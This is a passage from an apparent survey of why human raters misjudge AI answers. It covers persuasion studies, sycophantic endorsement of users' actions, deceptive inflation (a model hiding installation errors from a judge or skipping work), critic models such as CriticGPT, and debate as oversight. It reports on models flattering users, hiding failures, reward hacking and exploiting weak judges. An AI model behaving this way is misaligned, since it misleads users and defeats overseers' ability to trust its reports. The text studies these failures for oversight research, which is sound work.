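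An experiment on political persuasion controlled length more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (a June 2026 preprint, later revised), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had language models and human persuaders argue by text with online participants about ten UK policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

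The models wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points. Under those limits, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them and seen what the models would have written in their place.

Participants also rated the same models' arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale when the models were restricted to writing less and more slowly. The lower ratings may have been partly justified, since the restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

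Whether the claims were true made little difference. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". However, an automated system checked the claims, and any mistakes it made would have weakened that correlation. The comparison between 89% and 75% also rests on only 13 averages.

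The experts in the preprint's title were the models' rivals at persuasion, so the study doesn't show that models can talk experts into false beliefs. The people being persuaded were online survey participants, who were giving opinions on policies, which have no right answer, and were not asked to find errors. The models argued persuasively because the researchers had told them to, so the results don't show what preference training produces. A paid rater with sources to consult and a bonus for correct verdicts might do much better. The results apply more closely to someone judging a long answer on an unfamiliar subject after one reading. A reward model fitted to such impressions would favour answers with many claims, as the coverage-heavy rubrics did.

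The models' persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. A rating taken at the end of the conversation would have recorded the full effect, which is one argument for hindsight feedback.

### Flattery in personal advice

A liking for agreement is especially hard to correct when the person who asked for the advice also rates it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They included GPT-4o, so the rates describe an earlier generation of models than today's.

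On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time. In the paper, the models' rate is "48% higher", which means percentage points, since the chart labels each model with its distance from the human rate. The models therefore endorsed about 87% of actions on average. The Decoder reports gaps of 38 to 55 points.

The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The paper's headline figure of 49% is close to the average of the three results.

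These rates count only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, such replies made up 885 of 3,027 replies to general requests and 1,432 of 6,560 replies about harmful actions. Most replies took no explicit side, so the rates don't mean that a user who asks for advice will hear clear approval nine times out of ten.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to endorse their actions or not to. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing version, in points on seven-point scales.

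| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

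Participants rated the flattering version higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Each participant saw only one version, so no one compared the two directly. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", which suggests that asking users whether an answer was biased would not reveal the flattery.

Telling participants whether a person or an AI had written the reply did not protect them from being swayed by it. In the second experiment, the half who believed a person had written it trusted it more than those who believed an AI had written it, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far it swayed the two groups' judgement of the conflict.

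Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. In the live chats, nobody independent had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have deserved the endorsement. The imagined conflicts give better evidence that people overrate bad advice, because they came with an outside verdict, though only from Reddit. All three experiments are more relevant to users' thumbs-up ratings than to those of paid annotators.

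### Judges who see only part of the work

Even an unbiased judge with unlimited time can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory for a judge who sees some of what a model did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever outcome seems better given that belief.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value of everything that happened, $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value the judge would expect from the visible part. The judge can err in two directions:

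$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

$E^+$ measures how far the judge overestimates the result, and $E^-$ how far the judge underestimates it. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average errors. RLHF that treats the judge as seeing everything will maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, each by comparison with a policy that is truly optimal:

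- *Deceptive inflation*: $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. The policy looks better partly because the judge overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower. The judge underestimates the policy less, but the policy gives up real value.

In their examples, a model installs software and the judge reads only the log. In one, the model can send error messages where the log doesn't record them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation fails half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 because the user carries on unaware of it, and not trying 0. If the judge sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the model didn't try, the judge will value that log at −0.4.

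The other example has the opposite fault. A successful installation shows no message unless the model turns on a long, detailed log, which the user would rather not read. Suppose this installation always succeeds and is worth 6 without the log and 4 with it. A judge who sees no message thinks the model is equally likely to have done the work or skipped it.

| Invented example | Model's choice | True value | Apparent value |
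|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | Install, showing any errors | 2 | 2 |
| | Install, hiding any errors | 1 | 2.8 |
| Overjustification | Install quietly | 6 | 3 |
| | Install with the long log | 4 | 4 |

In both cases training favours the worse choice. A more suspicious judge would fix the first example, since training stops favouring hidden errors once the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%. In the second, a more trusting judge would favour the quiet installation over the long log, but would also reward skipping the work. A judge who is 90% confident that silence means success values a quiet installation at 5.4, and values skipping the work at 5.4 too because it leaves the same silent log. In the paper's simulation, where installations could fail visibly, a trusting judge led the model to skip the work altogether.

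The main theorem says that these are the only ways to fail, provided that the same events always look the same to the judge. If a policy is best by apparent value but not by true value, and the truly best policy is not best by apparent value, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

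Moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises the apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers the true value $J$, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which means $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar E^+$ along with higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ along with lower true value is called overjustification.

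The theorem shows why a majority vote wouldn't correct the customer's mistake. Nine customers who can't see the product data would all have the same reason to believe the chatbot. The theorem doesn't specify how large the loss will be, and the examples are deliberately tiny.

Developers might try to correct for what the judge couldn't see. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the judge's exact beliefs found it in three (one of them by luck, according to the researchers). Outside a simulation, nobody knows those beliefs exactly, and even perfect knowledge of them can leave it unclear what the judge values. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the model would have hidden an error, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, and someone who minds the hiding can give the same feedback as someone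 who doesn't.

### Why behaviour alone does not show which verdicts are mistakes

Suppose a rater keeps choosing confident answers that turn out to be wrong. The rater may want accuracy and mistake confidence for it, or may like confident answers, in which case the choices aren't mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any $R$, some planner would produce that behaviour from that $R$. Watching for longer doesn't help identify $R$, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the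 person will do.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any:

- the person wants nothing and just behaves this way;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds;
- the person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

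Each of these explanations adds only a few lines of code to the behaviour itself, which every explanation has to reproduce. A sensible explanation needs much more detail. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and a full account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper argues that sensible explanations are longer but does not prove it. It does prove that any explanation has a mirror image of similar length, with the opposite wants and an opposite planner. The rater who is right 16% of the time is a small example of this.

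Telling preferences from errors therefore requires assumptions that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Quality on reflection depends on the normative assumption that a considered verdict counts for more than a hurried one, and few people would object to that in the case of the 8K screen.

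The assumption is less secure when reflection can lead people to different conclusions. In a 1974 study that the paper cites, Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A developer who collects people's considered judgements has to decide which arguments they will hear first.

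### Testing the practical replies

Developers can still do a lot without solving the general problem, because on many tasks they can agree on what a mistake is. For example, they can have experts label a sample of answers and use those labels to correct cheaper ratings from ordinary raters. Suppose the sample shows that ordinary raters approve 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If they approve 78% of a model's answers, the developer can infer that 60% are right, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.

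The correction goes out of date as the model changes. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of them instead of 60%, overall approval rises to 82% with no change in accuracy. A developer still correcting with the old sample would conclude that 73% of the answers were right. The error could be larger in practice, because the false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points in the human study by Wen and colleagues. Experts therefore have to label new answers throughout training.

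Sample size is another limit. An error rate estimated from 300 expert labels is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. If only 30 of the answers are polished and wrong, a rate estimated from those 30 can be uncertain by up to 18 points. Expert labels can also be wrong, and critics have found errors in answers that annotators had rated flawless. For cases where raters lack information, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings from a partial view with a few expensive ones from a full view.

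Researchers can test whether raters notice faults by planting known errors in the answers they rate. Hosking and colleagues included pairs in which one answer had been written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated that answer lower more than 97% of the time. The same pool of workers missed many factual errors, so the check showed that they were paying attention but not that they could judge accuracy.

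Developers can plant known errors in a model's answers to estimate how many real errors raters miss, but the planted errors need to resemble the model's own. Suppose raters find 18 of 20 planted errors and flag 9 real ones. The developer might assume that raters catch 90% of real errors too, and estimate that there are 10. If raters catch only 40% of the real errors, there are about 22. Such a mismatch is likely after preference training, because the errors that remain are the ones raters tend to miss. The developer could draw new planted errors from the current model's wrong answers to questions where the right answer is known.

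Longer review should help when evaluators can find the answer by looking further. The evaluators in the reading study could have checked a quotation's context if they had had fifteen minutes instead of three. But one fifteen-minute review takes as much time as five three-minute reviews. If quick raters are each right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, which might match one careful rater. If an answer's polish lowers each quick rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and one careful rater is probably the better choice. That favours saving long reviews for polished answers to difficult questions, even when quick raters agree about them.

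More time alone may do little against flattery. People in the live chats had eight turns and knew their own conflicts better than anyone, yet they still rated the flattering model higher. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues varied how long people had, so neither study shows how much of the bias would remain if people had more time. In the persuasion experiment, participants changed their minds less when restricted models sent them shorter messages at a slower pace. This suggests that more time might help, but those participants also read far fewer claims, which may explain the whole difference.

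The most ambitious reply is to train a reward model only on easier cases, where people judge reliably, and hope that it generalises to harder ones. This avoids teaching it the mistakes people make on hard cases. But on easy cases, "is correct" and "looks correct to a careful person" give almost the same labels, so a reward model that has learned either one will fit the data. The two standards differ much only on hard cases, where the developer has no reliable labels to check which one the model learned.

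Developers can make the easy cases more informative by choosing ones where the better-looking answer is wrong, such as a confident, well-formatted solution with a wrong sum next to a clumsy one with the right answer. They can also test the reward model on hard questions whose answers they know but have kept out of training. Success would be good evidence that the reward model generalises to similar questions, but weaker evidence that it generalises to tasks where no one knows the answer, because the mistakes that fool people on those tasks may not appear in any test that people can mark.

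## Can models that criticise answers help people judge them?

When an answer is hard to judge, developers can have a critic model write down the answer's faults and let the judge decide whether those criticisms are fair.

Criticism from a model should help people judge answers because confirming a fault usually takes less work than finding it. Suppose a model claims that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629. A person checking this unaided has to add every column. If a critic model points out that the second digit should be a 4, the person only has to add 5 and 9. Some faults in prose are also easier to confirm than to find, such as a quotation that omits the next sentence of the source, which reverses its meaning.

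### An early test on summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained some of the first critics at OpenAI. Sums like this were a side exercise, and the main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The passage's last words, which name the game, confirm this.

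The team trained the critic to imitate critiques that people had written. They then asked labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. The model had written some of the summaries and people had written others. Some of those people had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was.

With the critiques, labellers found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These changes could also have happened because labellers accepted bad complaints. The hidden flaws are better evidence that the critiques helped, because labellers found them 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who had hidden the flaws also checked the labellers' other complaints, and judged about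 the same share valid with critiques (71%) as without (73%).

Most of the extra faults were minor, and labellers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The summaries were also fairly easy to check, taking people ten minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show how much critics help on hard tasks.

### What a model can detect and what it will criticise

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques report every flaw it can detect. They had a model write two answers to a question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used its written critiques, with a person judging whether each complaint was valid and how serious it was. If the first method picked better answers, the model had information about quality that its critiques did not convey.

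The estimates did better than the critiques on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between estimates and critiques on summaries did not shrink with model size. A developer who relies on written criticism could therefore miss faults that the model can detect.

The gap on summaries may have a more innocent explanation. A model can correctly judge whether a summary is flawed without identifying any particular fault. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to have flaws.

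Critics can also find faults that such estimates miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained classifiers to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The critic in that study was CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review programs written by ChatGPT. Its training used RLHF, with critiques in place of answers:

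1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's programs to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it included trivial or invented ones, and how good it was overall.
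3. The developers train a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that score well.

When reviewing a program, the critic also searches for a good critique. It must quote a piece of the code before commenting on it. It starts with four critiques, keeps the two with the highest scores and writes four continuations of each. After three rounds of continuations it has produced 4 + 3 × 2 × 4 = 28 critiques, and it picks the one that maximises

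$$r(\text{critique}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of quoted passages})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\lambda$ controls how much the search favours critiques with more complaints. For example, a critique with a score of 1.2 and two complaints ranks below one with a score of 0.9 and five complaints if $\lambda$ is above 0.1. The standard version of CriticGPT made about four complaints per program.

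### Why planted bugs give a firmer signal

If contractors had rated critiques of unaltered programs, they would often not have known what, if anything, was wrong with them. They might have been unable to check an obscure complaint, or failed to notice a serious fault that the critique missed. With a planted bug, they know of at least one fault that the critique should mention.

Contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about its other qualities. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the program had ordinary faults, but much less when it had a planted bug. Critic models trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than human raters judged that comparison.

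Planted bugs also have a drawback in that they differ from the mistakes models make on their own. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. Before the search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out of its critiques many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### What CriticGPT found

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on programs with naturally occurring errors. The programs came from OpenAI's ordinary rating work, where a person had already given each a low score and identified a clear fault. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about errors that people tend to miss.

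CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. ChatGPT with a suitable prompt also beat the reviewers. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that the reviewers wrote fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to find. McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could outperform the models.

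OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, hundreds in all, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

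The two percentages exaggerate the effect of reading a critique. The 24% covers only answers the critic had complained about, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Reading a critique may also have swayed some reviewers. Still, many of the complaints were probably correct, and an ordinary RLHF pipeline would have trained on these answers as examples of perfect work.

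### Finding faults and inventing them

Critiques with more complaints were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include one that didn't exist. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but many more than human reviewers did.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are faulty. A judge working alone notices six of the faulty answers and never rejects a sound one, so makes 14 mistakes. A critic model points out the faults in 16 of the faulty answers but also reports nonexistent faults in 20 sound ones. The judge accepts all 16 correct criticisms and some of the 20 false ones.

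| Invented example | Faulty answers approved | Sound answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Judge accepts 10% of invented complaints | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Judge accepts 50% of invented complaints | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Judge accepts 80% of invented complaints | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The critic helps only if the judge rejects more than half of the false complaints, and rejecting a false complaint can be harder than confirming a true one. A reviewer can confirm that a program fails on a certain input by running it once, but may have to understand the whole program to reject a false claim that it is insecure.

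In OpenAI's experiment, people filtered out some of CriticGPT's false complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer trivial or invented complaints than CriticGPT's. At the same rate of false complaints, their reviews were also more thorough than CriticGPT's, whatever its search setting.

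In a harder task, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a competition programming problem without running any code. Giving them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to problems this hard, but the critic had only one attempt at each. It was also an early version that did not use the search.

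Preference training creates a similar imbalance, because a policy gets many thousands of attempts at winning approval. A critic that reads each answer once may miss flaws in the answers the policy learns to give.

The team did not train a policy on ratings people made with CriticGPT's help, because separate training experiments would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but they warn that critics could introduce consistent errors of their own. If every rater reads comments from the same critic, a majority vote will not remove the errors it leads them to share.

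### Using criticism to revise an answer

A model can also use criticism to revise its answers, and developers can train it on the results. The best-known early version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model wrote answers, criticised them against written principles, and produced revised versions, which Anthropic then used to train it. People chose the principles, but the method could correct only faults that the model could recognise.

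Self-criticism can fail because whatever caused the mistake also affects the check. McAleese and colleagues conclude from earlier work that models have corrected themselves more reliably when they had extra information. For example, a failed test gives a model information it did not have when it wrote the program.

A revision can also be better just because it is a second attempt. Saunders and colleagues found that large models improved their summaries when they revised them with a critique, provided it was the best of several. But having the model write eight revisions without a critique and pick the best may have worked even better.

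Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, noticed that existing models for criticising mathematical solutions often repeated a solution's reasoning and then agreed with it. To change this, they had a 72-billion-parameter model criticise each step of a solution, then either check the step in a different way or look for flaws in its first critique. They kept the results that matched human labels, merged the two critiques, and trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on about 4,500 examples.

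They then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for naming the first wrong step, or for correctly reporting that there wasn't one, and 0 otherwise. People had labelled the steps in one version of the training data. In another, a program labelled them by cutting a solution off after each step and having a model finish it several times. If every attempt failed from some step onwards, the program marked that step as the first error.

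The team measured accuracy on wrong solutions and on right ones, then combined the two into an F1 score. Averaged over several benchmarks, the score rose from 34.1 for the original 7-billion-parameter model to 54.1 after imitation training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 63.5 with automatic labels and 67.1 with human labels. GPT-4o scored 58.2.

The researchers also gave the critiques to models that had attempted MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and asked them to revise the solutions the critic had rejected. The percentages below are shares of all the problems.

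| Model answering | Critic | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | – | – | 74.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | Itself | 0.8% | 2.6% | 72.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | DeepCritic | 4.6% | 1.4% | 77.2% |
| 72 billion parameters | None | – | – | 77.0% |
| 72 billion parameters | Untrained 7-billion model | 1.6% | 2.4% | 76.2% |
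| 72 billion parameters | DeepCritic | 7.0% | 2.0% | 82.0% |

The smaller model did worse when it used its own criticism, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected. DeepCritic also helped a model ten times its size. Unlike constitutional AI, the method trains only the critic, so the model that answers does not learn from its revisions.

An improvement after revision doesn't always come from good criticism. Another critic in the study, a small model trained by DeepSeek to reason at length, raised the smaller model's accuracy to 80.0%. But this critic often solved the problem itself and wrote the answer in its critique, so Yang and colleagues reported its results separately.

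DeepCritic can be right for the wrong reason, as can the reward models that write reasons for their verdicts. The paper's opening example is a problem about four consecutive positive even numbers whose sum is a perfect square. If the first number is $x$, the sum is $4x + 12 = y^2$. One step in the solution is the claim that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model accepted this step, while DeepCritic rejected it on the grounds that $y$ only has to be even.

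But the claim is true. If $y = 2k$, then $x = k^2 - 3$, and since $x$ is even, $k$ must be odd, which makes both $y-2$ and $y+2$ multiples of 4. The smallest solution is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where $y$ is 6. The step lacked a proper justification, so rejecting it may still have been fair. But DeepCritic's long, careful-looking argument left out the fact that $x$ is even, and the model's training had rewarded only its verdicts.

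One way to reward useful reasons is to check whether they lead to better revisions. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, had GPT-4 pick the better of two critiques, then tested that choice. For each critique, four small models each revised the original answer eight times. The team kept the pair as training data only if the preferred critique led to revisions with a higher average score.

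This method needs no human ratings of critiques. For mathematics, the score depended on whether the revised answer was right, and for most other tasks it came from a reward model. If that model gave longer answers higher scores, a suggestion to add detail could look more useful than a critique that identified a factual error.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge who can't tell whether a critique is fair might benefit from hearing a reply. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The central assumption is that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

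*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with difficult questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters had the story, but the judges did not. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater argued for one of them over three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. A program marked whether each of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story.

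The main comparison was with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier work, people who could read the story scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues expect readers to score at least that well on the questions they selected, because every annotator without a time limit had answered those correctly. Even measured against a perfect score, debate closed 70% of the gap left when human judges saw only the question and answers. However, the team chose its 21 human judges from 30 recruits, keeping those who agreed with the others and explained their choices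 well. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not improve accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them generate several arguments and having another model pick the most convincing. This made model judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for right answers because of their earlier training, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. In debate, however, more persuasive models became relatively better at defending the right answer.

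Ordinary preference training is closer to consultancy than to debate, because it rewards a single model for convincing a judge, with no opponent to argue back. These results suggest that adding an opponent could make persuading the judge depend more on being right. But the experiment selected among arguments without training any debaters, and a model trained to debate might find tactics that selection would not.

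The debates also depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent an alternative story that a judge who couldn't read the text could not disprove. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text, while a future model might reason in ways that a judge can't follow.

### Trials where debate helped less

Consultancy is a weak baseline, because real assistants are right more than half the time and can say what they think the answer is. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee models, used a stronger baseline called open consultancy, in which people consult a model that may argue for whichever answer it favours. In two studies, people with additional assistance did no better overall than people using open consultancy. The researchers knew of no published oversight method that had beaten open consultancy with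 human judges and a modern frontier model.

People's existing beliefs are another obstacle. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and found that it made people more accurate than consultancy did. The gain was largest, at 15.2%, among people with mainstream beliefs. Language models role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

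In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. It had no text hidden from the judges to draw on, so its advantage over them was its knowledge and skill. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

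Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Judges in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But 57.6% is modest for a choice between two answers, and it isn't clearly better than guessing. Based on the percentages, the debate group appears to have had 92 people, so the figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The group also started below 50%, so some of the rise could be regression to the mean.

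A second group read debates before discussing them with others, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That rise was in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. Combining independent votes gave better results, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more.

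Debate was less reliable with model judges. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not a significant change). The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak judge that starts out mostly right can therefore become less accurate when a strong debater defends the wrong answer.

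Carro and colleagues also summarise earlier null results. Short debates did not help people with QuALITY questions when the judge could see all the text the debaters had. In another study, where debaters and judges had the same information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering on their own.

Recent evidence also casts doubt on how much the truth helps a persuader. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true or false answers. The models were equally persuasive either way when participants were unsure, which is when judges most need help. Falsehoods did relatively worse only when participants were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. The paper studies persuasion rather than debate, so it doesn't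 show how an opponent's reply would affect these results.

Some researchers now use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and a judge gives a verdict. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts in place of people's. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They also cite a study in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

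*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly uses a critic's argument to help a weak judge decide what reward to give an answer. It cites earlier measurements on four oversight games in which debate did best when the gap in skill between judge and model was held fixed. But with every method, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

### Can a critic learn to sound perceptive?

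Training on human ratings can reward polish in critiques for the same reasons it can reward polish in answers. A confident complaint about security or an obscure special case may impress a rater who has no time to check it. The critic could then learn to write complaints that only look insightful. Judges would trust wrong answers less for bad reasons, or trust them more because the critic had drawn attention away from the real errors.

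Planting errors in answers is the best available way to avoid rewarding critiques that only sound plausible, because the rater then knows about at least one real fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater gives a critique 2 points for catching a bug they know about and 0.4 for each plausible comment they can't check. If nobody has told the rater about the bug, a critique that catches it earns only 0.4 for doing so, the same as for any other plausible comment.

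| Invented example | Score if the rater knows the bug | Score if the rater does not |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the bug and stops | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Misses the bug, adds four invented faults | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Catches the bug, adds four invented faults | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Knowing the bug keeps the empty critique from scoring higher than the accurate one, but the critique padded with four invented faults still gets the highest score. CriticGPT's contractors also rated critiques for invented and trivial problems, and they were instructed to prefer accurate and concise ones. But they could check critiques against a known answer only for the bug they had planted, and the reward model learned to predict their overall ratings.

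Developers can test for padding by giving the critic programs they have good reason to believe are correct and counting its complaints. They can also measure whether the critic helps judges reach more correct verdicts on questions with known answers. OpenAI measured this in its competition-programming experiment, and the critiques did not help. In a debate, an opponent can expose an empty complaint, but this works only if the judge can tell when the opponent has done so.

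A critic's success at finding planted errors is also weak evidence that it can find faults nobody thought to plant. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which should produce errors closer to those a model makes naturally. But whoever plants an error must know that it is one, so the method cannot directly reward a critic for finding a kind of mistake that neither people nor models have recognised.

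## Does it help to judge an answer after its consequences are known?

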